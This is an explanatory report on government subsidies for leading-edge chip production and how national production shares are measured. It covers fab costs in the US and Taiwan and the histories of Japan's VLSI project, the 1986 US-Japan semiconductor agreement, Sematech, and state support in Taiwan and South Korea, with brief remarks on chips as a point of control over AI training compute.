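# Subsidy targets for leading-edge chip production and what they mean for the control of AI compute

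## Leading-edge chips, AI compute and how a national share is counted

A semiconductor chip is a small piece of silicon carrying electronic circuits. Logic chips process data and memory chips store it. Leading-edge chips are made with the most advanced manufacturing processes in commercial use, and they include the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's leading-edge logic chips. Over the past decade or so, China, the United States, the European Union and Japan have put large sums of public money into making more advanced chips at home. Several have set numerical targets, such as a fifth of world production or a given share of the chips they use.

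Leading-edge chips also matter for control of AI. Training a very capable AI model takes so much computing power ("compute") that doing it on older chips costs much more, so access to leading-edge chips affects who can train one. Whether factory subsidies help or hinder control over that access depends on how chips are made and on what total a "20 per cent" target refers to.

### From design to data centre

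Nvidia is a "fabless" company, meaning that it designs its processors for AI data centres and pays another company to make them. A company that makes chips to other firms' designs is a foundry, and the largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Vision for Success* (2023), published by NIST, the US agency that runs the American subsidy programme, traces part of East Asia's lead to this division of labour. A foundry draws orders from many customers, and those orders pay for the next plant.

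The foundry makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, in a factory called a fab. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors* describes hundreds of steps that repeat in cycles: printing a pattern with light (lithography), laying down thin films, implanting ions, heating the wafer, etching material away, and polishing the surface flat. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it.

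The usual measure of a fab's size is wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins to process in a month. Some chips on every wafer fail, so output also depends on the yield, the fraction of chips that work. Yield falls as chips get bigger, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model the yield is e^(−D×A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip in square centimetres. If there are 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of one square centimetre yields about 90 per cent and an AI processor of eight square centimetres about 45 per cent. Makers salvage some of the failed chips by switching off the faulty parts.

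This matters when a new plant reports good results. The head of TSMC's Arizona subsidiary said in October 2024 that early yield there was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025), in *TSMC Overseas Fabs*, point out that Arizona was mostly making chips of around 100 square millimetres, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia processors of nearly 800. Taiwan had also been running the process in volume for more than two years. They still consider the result a good sign, which seems fair.

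After fabrication, manufacturers test the wafer, cut it into separate chips and package them. Packaging is itself a difficult step for AI chips. The processor can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so the packager places it close to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and joins them into one unit. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all the HBM. TSMC also does most of the packaging, using a method it calls CoWoS. The finished unit goes into a server in a data centre, often one owned by a large cloud company.

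Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered estimates of how concentrated each stage is. Most are market figures for 2025.

| Stage | Who leads | Share of the world market |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Three firms | 74% |
| AI chips | Nvidia | about 86% |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% |
| Fab equipment, all kinds | Five firms | 70% |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% |
| Making leading-edge logic chips | Fabs in Taiwan | 92% |
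| High-bandwidth memory | The largest of three makers | about 57% |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | 90% |
| Cloud infrastructure | Three firms | 63% |

The 92 per cent figure for Taiwan may be out of date, because Akimitsu takes it from work published in 2021, before TSMC had made any chips in Arizona. But Patel and colleagues, writing in December 2025, still put Taiwan above 90 per cent of world capacity at advanced nodes, so the older figure may still be close.

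The table also implies that a wafer finished in Arizona still needs memory and packaging to become an AI chip. In 2023, most of the world's packaging capacity was in East and Southeast Asia. NIST warned that year that building fabs without packaging plants would limit how much security the United States gained.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Akimitsu cites an estimate that it has doubled about every six months over the deep-learning era, or quadrupled every year. A developer can keep up by training for longer, using more chips or using better ones. Training for longer delays the model. Adding chips requires more electricity and more wiring between them, and eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting for each other. Each newer manufacturing process fits more transistors into the same area and reduces the energy used per operation,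 so a developer confined to older chips pays more for the same model and gets it later. This is why some governments treat the newest chips as a point of control over AI.

### Where the leading edge begins

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process, or node, with a number of nanometres, such as 28 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm. The numbers were originally measurements of a component, but today nothing in a "3 nm" chip has to measure three nanometres.

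A subsidy programme needs a more precise definition. NIST's *Notice of Funding Opportunity*, which set the terms for American chip grants from 2023, defines leading-edge fabs as those using "the most advanced front-end fabrication processes" (front-end meaning the work on the wafer, before packaging). For logic chips, this "currently" includes fabs that produce at high volume with EUV machines. NAND flash, which keeps data with the power off, must have at least 200 layers. DRAM, a computer's working memory, must have a half-pitch (half the spacing of the repeated lines) of 13 nm or less. The next category is "current-generation" chips, up to 28 nm, followed by "mature" chips.

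The EUV test is broad enough that it would include TSMC's N6, a process in the 7 nm family that uses EUV. McKinsey Global Institute sets a much stricter threshold, at nodes of two to three nanometres and smaller. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes 4 nm chips, so it is leading-edge under the American definition but not under McKinsey's.

The boundary of the leading edge also moves, even when the fabs don't change. According to McKinsey, Taiwanese and Korean producers build when a node is at or near the frontier, collect the high early prices, and then keep making the same chips in the same fab after the frontier has moved on. A latecomer has less time at the frontier. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the 4 nm fab was still increasing production, and that equipment would start to arrive at the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and at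 the third in September 2027. If officials redraw the boundary at the newest one or two nodes, a plant can stop counting toward the national share even though nothing inside it has changed, whereas it would still count if they kept the EUV test until 2030.

### Four ways to count a share

Targets for chip production use four measures. All go by where the fab stands, whoever owns it, so TSMC's Arizona output is American.

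- **Share of world capacity** = wafer starts per month at home ÷ wafer starts per month worldwide
- **Share of world production value** = value of chips made at home ÷ value of chips made worldwide
- **Share of chips consumed at home** = value of chips both made and used at home ÷ value of all chips used at home
- **Self-sufficiency rate** = value of all chips made at home ÷ value of all chips used at home

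The third and fourth measures are both meant to show the share of a country's consumption that domestic production meets. People often use their names interchangeably, but they treat exports differently. A country that exports all its output and imports everything it uses scores zero on the third measure and may score 100 per cent on the fourth. The fourth is easier to calculate, because unfinished chips cross several borders before anyone uses them and nobody tracks them all.

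The US Department of Commerce projects that the United States will have 20 per cent of world leading-edge logic manufacturing by 2030. The European Union states its own 20 per cent target as a share of value, and China's best-known target is a self-sufficiency rate. Even official documents blur such measures. NIST wrote in 2023 that the United States had about 10 per cent of world commercial *production*. *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives 10 per cent as the American share of world *capacity* in 2022, down from 37 per cent in 1990. Both figures may be right, but neither can be worked out from the other alone.

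Now an invented example. A country runs 100,000 wafer starts a month in a world of 1,000,000, a share of 10 per cent. Over eight years it doubles its capacity to 200,000. Meanwhile the world total, including the new domestic fabs, grows to 1,800,000. The share is now 200,000 ÷ 1,800,000, or 11.1 per cent. In general:

new share = old share × (growth factor at home ÷ growth factor of the world)

which here is 10% × (2 ÷ 1.8). To reach 20 per cent in that world the country would have needed 360,000 wafer starts, 3.6 times what it began with. Even if nobody else had built anything, doubling would have fallen short: the new fabs enlarge the world total as well, and 200,000 out of 1,100,000 is 18.2 per cent.

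On 1 July 2026 President Trump said that the expansion of TSMC's Arizona site would raise the American share of the chip market to 50 per cent. According to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026), Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, answered that TSMC had announced 16 plants under construction or planned in Taiwan, including packaging plants, and that the United States could never build as many. A count of plants ignores their size, and some of the 16 are only planned. Still, the arithmetic behind the minister's point is sound, because the American share can rise at Taiwan's expense only if Arizona grows faster than Taiwan.

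The choice of measure can matter more than the growth. Suppose the invented country still has 200,000 wafer starts, all in use, and its fabs make older chips worth $3,000 a wafer against a world average of $6,000. Its yearly output is then worth $7.2 billion and the world's $129.6 billion. Suppose also that the country uses $12 billion worth of chips a year and exports half of what it makes.

| Measure | Sum | Result |
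|---|---|---|
| Share of world capacity | 200,000 ÷ 1,800,000 | 11.1% |
| Share of world production value | $7.2bn ÷ $129.6bn | 5.6% |
| Share of chips consumed at home | $3.6bn ÷ $12bn | 30% |
| Self-sufficiency rate | $7.2bn ÷ $12bn | 60% |
| Share of world leading-edge capacity | no EUV fabs | 0% |

Every row covers the same fabs, but the national share changes with the counting method. A minister could correctly report a share of 60 per cent while an opponent correctly reported zero.

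### What a subsidy has to offset

Governments pay companies to build chip plants domestically because companies would otherwise mostly build where it is cheaper. Governments have several ways of doing this, and the United States has used or threatened to use nearly all of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

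A grant is money the company keeps, usually paid out as it finishes agreed stages of the work. A loan must be repaid, so the subsidy is only the difference between the government's interest rate and the market rate. With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay a private lender if the company cannot. A tax credit reduces the company's tax bill by a percentage of its investment, and any project that meets the rules can claim it without being selected by an official. In 2025 Congress raised the US credit from 25 per cent to 35 per cent for buildings and equipment that come into service after the end of that year. An equity stake gives the government shares in return for its money. In August 2025 the US government converted its award to Intel into a 9.9 per cent holding.

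A tariff raises the price of imported chips instead of lowering the price of domestic ones, and chip buyers pay for it instead of taxpayers. President Trump argued in March 2025 that tariffs were the better incentive and that Congress should scrap the grants.

Published estimates of the gap these instruments have to close range from under 10 per cent to a factor of five, largely because they measure different things.

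The highest estimate of the US cost premium is for construction. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC in July 2026 that building a fab in the United States costs roughly four to five times as much as in Taiwan, TrendForce reported. McKinsey Global Institute estimates that it costs at least twice as much, based on a model of a 28 nm fab that excludes equipment. Longer construction times are part of the reason. Fabs in Taiwan and mainland China usually start production 12 to 16 months after construction begins, compared with 24 months for American and European fabs.

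The lowest estimate is for the finished wafer, which TechInsights' *TSMC's True Cost* (2025) says costs TSMC less than 10 per cent more to process in Arizona than in Taiwan. Equipment makes up well over two-thirds of the cost, and the machines cost much the same everywhere. Labour is under 2 per cent, so even a 200 per cent difference in labour costs has little effect on the total. McKinsey attributes about half of the gap between Taiwan and the United States to labour, but its figure is for 28 nm, where equipment is only about 35 per cent of the total and wages are a larger share.

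A wafer cost gap of under 10 per cent is hard to reconcile with construction that costs four and a half times as much. In McKinsey's model, construction accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of a wafer's cost over the life of the plant. Multiplying that part by four and a half raises the wafer's cost by some 35 to 50 per cent, before counting higher wages. For the gap to stay under 10 per cent, construction would have to be less than 3 per cent of the cost. Its share is surely smaller at the leading edge than at 28 nm, but it seems doubtful that it is that small.

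Production volume explains another part of the spread. Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable* repeats an estimate from SemiAnalysis, the newsletter Patel and colleagues write for, that a 5 nm wafer costs $16,123 to make in the United States and $6,681 in Taiwan, a ratio of 2.4. Depreciation spreads the cost of a fab's buildings and machines over the wafers made during their working life. As Wccftech explains, a plant that makes a quarter as many wafers from the same outlay has four times the depreciation per wafer. If depreciation is two-thirds of the cost of a Taiwanese wafer, quadrupling it triples the total. A ratio of 2.4 is therefore believable for a small, new site, and it should fall as production increases.

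TSMC's own accounts allow a rough check on overseas costs. In October 2025 the company forecast that its new overseas fabs would lower its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later on (TSMC, 2025). The effect on those fabs' own margin is much larger, because more than 90 per cent of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan. If the overseas fabs bring in a tenth of revenue, a company-wide drag of two to three points means their margin is 20 to 30 points below Taiwan's. The company-wide margin was 67.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). At equal prices, that would put overseas costs at roughly 1.7 to 2 times the Taiwanese level, and higher still if the revenue share is below a tenth. Patel and colleagues report an earlier gap at WaferTech, the fab TSMC set up in Washington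 state in the 1990s, where margins on identical products stayed 20 to 25 per cent below those in Taiwan even after four years of work to fix the fab's problems.

The TechInsights figure therefore looks too low for the overseas fabs as they run now, though it may be a fair guide to what a large, full site could reach. A fab can still make money despite a gap of this size when prices are so far above costs. TrendForce reported that TSMC's Arizona subsidiary earned NT$17.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier, although analysts expect depreciation on the next fabs to reduce its earnings.

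Whether a subsidy offsets the extra cost of building a fab in the United States depends partly on how much more construction costs there. A hypothetical fab might need $16 billion of equipment and, in Taiwan, $4 billion of construction. If construction costs four and a half times as much in the United States, the total rises from $20 billion to $34 billion. A 35 per cent tax credit on the total returns $11.9 billion and leaves the company paying $22.1 billion, about a tenth more than in Taiwan. If construction costs only twice as much, the company pays $15.6 billion after the credit, well below the Taiwanese cost. This calculation ignores Taiwan's own support for its chipmakers. McKinsey gets a similar result for Germany, where aid worth about half of the investment lowers the cost of a 28 nm wafer from about $4,000 to $3,000, close to the Taiwanese figure.

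Companies get grants and credits of this kind once, for construction and equipment, but higher wages, thinner local supply chains and half-empty production lines cost them money every year the fab runs. McKinsey considers a transparent subsidy per wafer the most effective form of support, since a company collects it only by producing.

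## Chip programmes in Japan and the United States, 1976 to 1996

Between 1976 and 1996 the governments of Japan and the United States paid for shared chip research and bargained over prices and market shares, but did little to fund chip plants. Japan began in 1976 with the VLSI project, which brought rival companies into one laboratory. American chipmakers blamed the project for their losses in the years that followed, and in 1986 their government obtained a trade agreement that set a goal of 20 per cent for foreign companies' share of the Japanese market. A year later 14 American companies and the Defense Department set up Sematech, a research consortium modelled partly on the Japanese project.

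Japan took the lead in memory chips, and the American industry recovered. It is much less certain that the programmes caused either, because exchange rates, demand for computers and the strength of South Korean rivals all changed in the same years.

### Japan's VLSI project

Very large-scale integration (VLSI) means putting a great many transistors on one chip. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted Japan's computer makers to match IBM's next machine, so it chose only five companies for the programme: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. All of them made general-purpose computers except Toshiba, which had already stopped. Sharp and Matsushita, which used chips in consumer electronics, took no part (Sigurdson, 2004, *VLSI Revisited*).

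METI, MITI's successor, puts the total cost at around 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion. At the exchange rates of the late 1970s, the government's share was between $100 million and $145 million. Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, gives a higher figure of $200 million, plus interest-free loans. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which lobbies for American chipmakers, claimed in 1983 that all Japanese government help from 1976 to 1982, including tax breaks, totalled between $507 million and $2 billion.

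The five companies and a state laboratory sent researchers to a joint laboratory. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan calls it the centre of the project in *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. It stood on NEC's premises, with its own entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain no advantage. The researchers worked on printing finer patterns and on the quality of silicon crystals. They shared what they learned about manufacturing, but each company developed and sold its own chips. Canon and Nikon supplied equipment for a fee but could not see the results.

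Japanese companies' share of the world market for DRAM memory chips rose from under 30 per cent in 1978 to 75 per cent in 1986, while the American share fell from 70 to 20 per cent. Sigurdson describes a consensus that the project was an exceptional success in promoting technology, but the project's dates only partly fit the rise in market share. The 16K DRAM, which holds about 16,000 bits, came onto the market in 1976, the year the project began, so the joint laboratory can have contributed little to it. Japanese companies still had 40 per cent of that market by 1979. According to Irwin, American companies had been cautious about building new plants after the recession of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it surged in 1977, whereas Japanese companies had the capacity to do so.

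The VLSI project may have mattered more for the next generation, the 64K chip, where Japanese companies had 70 per cent of the market by the end of 1981. But from 1978 to 1985 those companies also put about 28 per cent of their sales into capital spending, compared with 16 per cent for American companies, and their ties to large banks let them keep investing through a recession. Sigurdson estimates that the project added research money worth 3 to 4 per cent of Japanese chip sales in its early years. The government paid about two-fifths of that, so the subsidy was between 1 and 2 per cent of sales, which was large for research but very small compared with the spending on fabs.

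There were other causes too. The dollar rose steeply in the early 1980s, which made American chips expensive abroad. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative presented evidence that Japanese 16K chips had far fewer defects than American ones. Fransman (2009) writes in *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980* that Japan had already narrowed the technology gap considerably by 1976, partly because of earlier government policies. NTT, the state telephone monopoly, had its own VLSI programme, which the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits with leading the development of the type of memory chip that became Japan's mainstay.

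Sigurdson also reports a different view from some company insiders, who thought the project helped only Japan's equipment makers and that the chip companies joined because the money was free. The researchers wrongly expected that chipmakers would soon need electron beams to draw fine patterns, when in fact engineers kept improving lithography with ordinary light. Between a quarter and a third of the budget reportedly went on American machines. Japan's equipment makers did succeed, however, so the insiders may have a point. Nikon brought out its own lithography machine in 1980 and Canon followed in 1983, and within a few years they had taken most of a market in which one American company, GCA, had held about 90 per cent.

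MITI picked the country's largest computer makers for the VLSI project, and they would probably have led in memory chips without it, so comparing them with outsiders cannot show how much the project helped. Japan's later history offers a weak test. When the chip industry slumped in the 1990s, policymakers launched what *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) calls an "armada" of projects on the VLSI model. In 2004, Sigurdson found that there were many such consortia but that the industry was still losing ground. Shared research was evidently not enough without the investment and booming demand of the earlier period, though it may have helped when Japan had both.

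### The 1986 agreement and its 20 per cent goal

Chip prices collapsed in 1985. During the early and mid-1980s, all but two of the American companies that sold DRAMs on the open market stopped making them. American producers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping (selling abroad below cost or below the home price), and the SIA complained that Japanese buyers shut out foreign chips. Japan signed an agreement with the United States on 2 September 1986, when heavy anti-dumping duties were about to become final.

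The public text of *Arrangement between the Government of Japan and the Government of the United States* (1986), as circulated by the world trade body GATT, specifies no market share. Japan promises only to "impress upon" its chip users the need to take advantage of foreign supply. Both governments, which now subsidise new fabs, also declare their intention to avoid policies that "stimulate inordinate increases in semiconductor production capacity".

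The 20 percent figure appeared in a secret letter, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986). In it, the Japanese government "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign companies' sales will reach "at least slightly above 20 percent" of the Japanese market in five years, and "considers that this can be realized". American officials treated this as a commitment, but Japanese officials denied that it was one. Because the letter was secret, the Americans could not use it publicly to support their case.

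The letter counts sales by "foreign capital-affiliated companies", so whether a chip counted as foreign depended on who owned the seller. Chips that Texas Instruments made in its Japanese plants counted as foreign. Today's production targets are based on the fab's location instead.

The reason for the 20 per cent goal is unclear. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Absurd "20% Share Problem"*, Japanese companies had 20 per cent of the American market and the Americans wanted the same in Japan. But Irwin puts Japan's share of American chip consumption at 12.3 per cent in 1984 and 9.8 per cent in 1986. Japanese companies did have about 20 per cent of the American DRAM market, which may be where the comparison came from.

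The two sides did not agree on the measurement either. Shortly before the agreement expired in 1991, Tech Monitor reported that the foreign share was 13.1 per cent by the American count and 17.9 per cent by the Japanese one. Irwin's series seems to follow the American count:

| Period | Foreign share of the Japanese chip market |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 1986 | 8.5% |
| First quarter of 1987 | 9.0% |
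| Third quarter of 1989 | 13.6% |
| First quarter of 1991 | 13.4% |
| Fourth quarter of 1992 | 20.2% |
| Mid-1993 | nearly 18% |

In April 1987 President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His officials attributed $165 million of this to the lack of progress on market share and the rest to continued dumping in other countries. When the two governments renewed the agreement in June 1991, they moved the 20 per cent figure into the public text, with a new deadline at the end of 1992. They also declared that the figure was not a guarantee, a ceiling or a floor.

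Foreign companies reached the goal in the last quarter before the deadline, to almost everyone's surprise. Pressure probably explains part of the rise. MITI surveyed Japanese companies about their plans to buy foreign chips, and Tech Monitor reported that Japanese officials privately agreed the share would not have reached even 13.1 per cent without the agreement. But the share rose by about five points in the first five years and then by almost seven in less than two. Irwin attributes the late jump to weakness in the Japanese economy. He rejects the idea that Japanese buyers had moved towards products American companies were strong in, such as Intel's processors, because sales figures for individual products largely don't support it.

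The agreement affected memory prices sooner. Every quarter, the US Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company based on its costs. The first minimums were calculated from old production data, and by late September 1986 the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Prices elsewhere stayed low, so traders bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the border by car. A car boot held about 25,000 chips, so at a price difference of $2 a chip, one trip could bring in more than $40,000.

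MITI could not set prices in other countries, so it restricted supply. It issued production forecasts as guidance, delayed export licences for companies that ignored them and in February 1987 recommended a 10 per cent cut in output. The SIA, which had demanded higher Japanese prices, protested at the artificial shortage. The price of a 256K DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although a memory chip's price normally falls a long way at that stage in its life.

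Demand from computer makers also surged in 1988, and Irwin thinks the surge and the production cuts together caused the price rise. Two comparisons suggest that the agreement contributed. Long-term contract prices inside Japan, where the minimums did not apply, hardly moved, although contract prices are slow to move anyway. The American minimums also covered EPROMs, a kind of memory chip that keeps its data with the power off, yet EPROM prices did not jump. American companies had never left that market, so Japanese producers could not create a shortage by cutting production. A minimum price seems to have done the most damage where one country's companies already dominated supply.

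Japanese chipmakers gained the most, making an estimated $1.2 billion in 1988 on the newer one-megabit DRAM alone. In *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, Baldwin (1994) calculates that Japanese firms made up about 90 per cent of the memory producers whose profits the price floor protected. He concludes that the floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because Japanese computer makers kept paying less for memory than their foreign competitors. High prices also led Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai in South Korea to enter the market sooner.

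Two American companies gained as well. DRAMs brought in as much as 60 per cent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years. But none of the companies that had left the DRAM business came back. Several of them, with IBM's support, planned a joint venture called US Memories in 1989, but it collapsed within months for lack of money and committed buyers. Irwin cites a rough estimate by Hufbauer and Elliott that American chipmakers gained $260 million, foreign chipmakers gained $835 million and American buyers lost $1.2 billion. They also estimated that 2,300 chip jobs were added, which means buyers lost about $520,000 for each job.

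American computer makers organised against the price rules, and the 1991 renewal of the agreement dropped them. The market-share goal lasted until the agreement expired in July 1996. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had argued in *The Japan-U.S. Semiconductor Arrangement* that the agreement had "completed its role" and needed no extension.

### Sematech

Sematech (short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology) began in 1987 with a budget of roughly $200 million a year. The Defense Department paid just under half, so that the armed forces would not depend on foreign chips. The member companies paid the rest, each owing 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Federal funding ended in 1996, after about eight years and roughly $800 million.

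Sematech, which never sold chips, at first bought machines, tested them on its own production line in Austin, Texas, and passed on what it learned about making finer circuits. More than half of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies. Around 1990 it shifted to paying American equipment makers to develop better machines. It spent less than $30 million on these projects in 1989 and about $130 million of its $233 million budget in 1991. Three members, LSI Logic, Micron and Harris, left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that Sematech had given up its original purpose to hand out grants to suppliers.

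Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked how consortium membership affected a company's own research budget. They compared two hypotheses. The first was that the consortium committed members to more of the research that companies tend to underfund because rivals can copy it. Members' total research spending should then rise, by up to 1 per cent of sales, and there is an argument for a subsidy. The second was that the consortium let members share results that each would otherwise have paid for alone. Members' spending should then fall, and Irwin and Klenow saw no reason for public money in that case, since companies gain from sharing without it.

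They took accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 American companies, including six of the 14 Sematech members, and estimated:

R&D ÷ sales = a × membership + b × (last year's R&D ÷ sales) + effects for each company, each year and the company's age

The coefficient *a*, the immediate effect of belonging to Sematech, was estimated at between −1.0 and −1.8 percentage points. The paper multiplies a typical reduction of 1.4 points by the members' 1991 sales of $20.7 billion and concludes that Sematech cut their research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 per cent of the research spending of all the companies in the sample. The paper presents this as support for the sharing hypothesis.

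Sematech could have cut its members' research spending by 1.4 per cent of sales even if most of its work was of little use to any one member. In their simplified model, 14 equal members each pay in 1 per cent of their sales and the government matches it, so a member gets access to $28 of research for every dollar it contributes. If each dollar of joint research replaces θ dollars of a member's own research, the member's total research spending falls by (28θ − 1) per cent of sales. A fall of 1.4 points implies a θ of about 0.09, so each Sematech dollar needed to replace only about nine cents of a member's own research.

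The estimate has weaknesses, some of which Irwin and Klenow point out. Companies chose whether to join, and the method measures only how members changed relative to non-members. The sample also leaves out members whose main business was not chips, including IBM.

In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang found more serious problems when they obtained some of the original data. The published table had swapped the results for research as a share of sales and as a share of assets, and one coefficient, printed as −1.04, should have been −0.01. In the corrected table, membership had practically no effect over the full period with all companies weighted equally, and an effect of −1.5 points with larger companies weighted more heavily. The $300 million figure therefore holds only with the heavier weighting for larger companies. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in producing chips,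 and ten designed chips without making them.

Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five years of data. This made the estimates less precise, and they concluded only that Sematech seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat. They also rejected the argument that lower spending counts against a subsidy. Two companies might, for example, need to complete the same preliminary work before starting different projects, with neither able to afford it alone. If they split that work, both projects may go ahead, and sharing will have led to more research. Even when rivals learn nothing from an invention, society can gain more from it than the inventor earns. Flamm and Wang seem right that we can't judge whether the public money was well spent from the size of members' research budgets.

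People who credit Sematech with the American recovery rely mostly on what its members said and did. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better yields and more efficient production, for contributions of about $17 million a year. One member told Irwin and Klenow that Sematech was "a key ingredient in the resurgence" of the industry. A dissertation by Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found that around Sematech's technical announcements, share prices rose for members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, but hardly at all for specialist chipmakers such as Intel. Some non-members also seemed to benefit, which would be an argument for a subsidy.

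Flamm and Wang put most weight on the fact that when the subsidy ended in 1996, Sematech's members carried on and paid more than they had before. That is good evidence that Sematech was worth its fees to them. It does not show that Sematech would have existed without the government's money at the start, or that it rescued the industry.

The timing of the American chip industry's recovery suggests that Sematech did not rescue it. American chip companies' profits began to rise in 1988, within months of Sematech's opening and before its research could have reached many factories. By then the dollar had fallen a long way, and the 1986 agreement had weakened Japanese competition. Demand was also shifting towards products that American companies made well. Between 1988 and 1992 the market for microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20 per cent a year, while the memory market grew by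 about 7 per cent. Japan was also losing ground in memory to Samsung, which had nothing to do with Sematech and overtook Toshiba as the largest DRAM maker.

Sematech's later work with equipment makers might have had a clearer effect. Executives from member companies told the GAO in 1991 that they had begun to buy more American machines. Flamm and Wang tested whether suppliers that cooperated with Sematech spent more on research than other suppliers did. Most of their estimates were positive, but none was precise enough to rule out zero. American companies did not regain the lead in lithography that GCA had lost. Nikon and Canon still held it in the early 1990s, and ASML, a Dutch company, then began to catch up with them.

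## State support for chipmaking in Taiwan and South Korea

In the mid-1970s, when Japan's computer makers were starting the VLSI project, Taiwan and South Korea did little more than assemble chips for foreign companies. Today TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, and two South Korean companies lead in memory. Both governments helped start the industry. Taiwan's government built a laboratory and turned parts of it into companies, while South Korea's pushed and financed large existing companies.

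### Taiwan: ITRI and TSMC

Taiwan's government formed the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 from three research centres. Its founder, the minister Y.S. Sun, had discussed Taiwan's prospects with Pan Wen-Yuan, an engineer at the American electronics company RCA. According to the National Academies' *Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute*, they decided that Taiwan should make chips, that it would need American technology, and that Chinese engineers at American companies could help.

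Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) licensed RCA's chip process in 1975 and sent engineers to RCA for several months of training. It then ran a pilot plant at public expense. In 1980 the government opened a science park next to ITRI, in Hsinchu. It also offered chip companies cheap loans, tax breaks and low-cost land. ITRI's plant became United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) in 1981, which Taiwan Today describes as Taiwan's first semiconductor company. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) argues that the state played a larger part in Taiwan than in Japan or South Korea because Taiwan's private companies were small or medium-sized.

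Morris Chang, who had run the chip business at Texas Instruments, became president of ITRI in 1985. In a 2007 *Oral History Interview* for SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, he said RCA's process was probably a generation behind the leaders when ITRI bought it. By 1987, after 12 years of further work, ITRI was two and a half generations behind. Chang thought a laboratory without commercial production could not keep pace with companies like Intel.

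Within weeks of Chang's arrival, the minister K.T. Li gave him a few days to plan a new chip company. Chang concluded that Taiwan had little or no strength in research, circuit design, marketing or intellectual property, and that its one potential strength was manufacturing wafers. A foundry needed no designs of its own and only a simple sales operation. It was also less exposed to patent disputes, which at the time were mostly about circuit designs. The model also suited a small economy, because a foundry can fill its plant with orders from all over the world and does not depend on demand at home.

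Almost nobody wanted a foundry, because big chipmakers had their own fabs and would send out only work they had no room for or were losing money on. But Chang had met many designers who wanted to start companies and could not afford a fab. He hoped they would become his customers, though he doesn't claim to have foreseen it.

Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest in TSMC. TechInsights gives the founding shares as 48.3 per cent for a state development fund and 27.5 per cent for the Dutch company Philips, with the rest coming from Taiwanese companies under government pressure. The founders first put in $48 million, and two more rounds in 1988 brought the total to $282 million. SemiWiki reports that Philips paid $58 million for its stake, which presumably includes later payments, since it is more than the whole first round. If the state kept its share throughout, it contributed about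 $136 million.

TSMC started production in 1987 in a fab it leased from ITRI, and lost money that year and again in 1990. The few fabless companies at the time mostly used Japanese manufacturers, whose technology they trusted more. Many new fabless companies appeared from about 1991, especially in the United States, and TSMC grew with them. In 1996 its net income was $718.5 million on sales of $1.45 billion, according to the company history *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd*.

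### South Korea's memory programme

The South Korean government named semiconductors a strategic product in its plan for 1977–81, when income per head was $459, about the same as Guatemala's. The state controlled bank lending and steered cheap loans to the industries in its plans. It also protected the home market, built an industrial estate for chip and computer makers, and founded a research institute, ETRI. Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar (now LG) went into chips. They were already large conglomerates, known as chaebol, whose other businesses could support a new chip business for years.

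Goldberg and colleagues, citing earlier histories, report that the South Korean government paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s. When the communications ministry wanted a Korean telephone exchange, it also used its control over telecoms purchasing to persuade foreign suppliers such as Ericsson to share some of their technology and train ETRI's staff. The chaebol formed 22 foreign alliances for chip technology between 1983 and 1985, mostly with American companies. Each of the three chaebol also bought companies based in the United States. Japanese companies shared much less because they expected the Koreans to become competitors.

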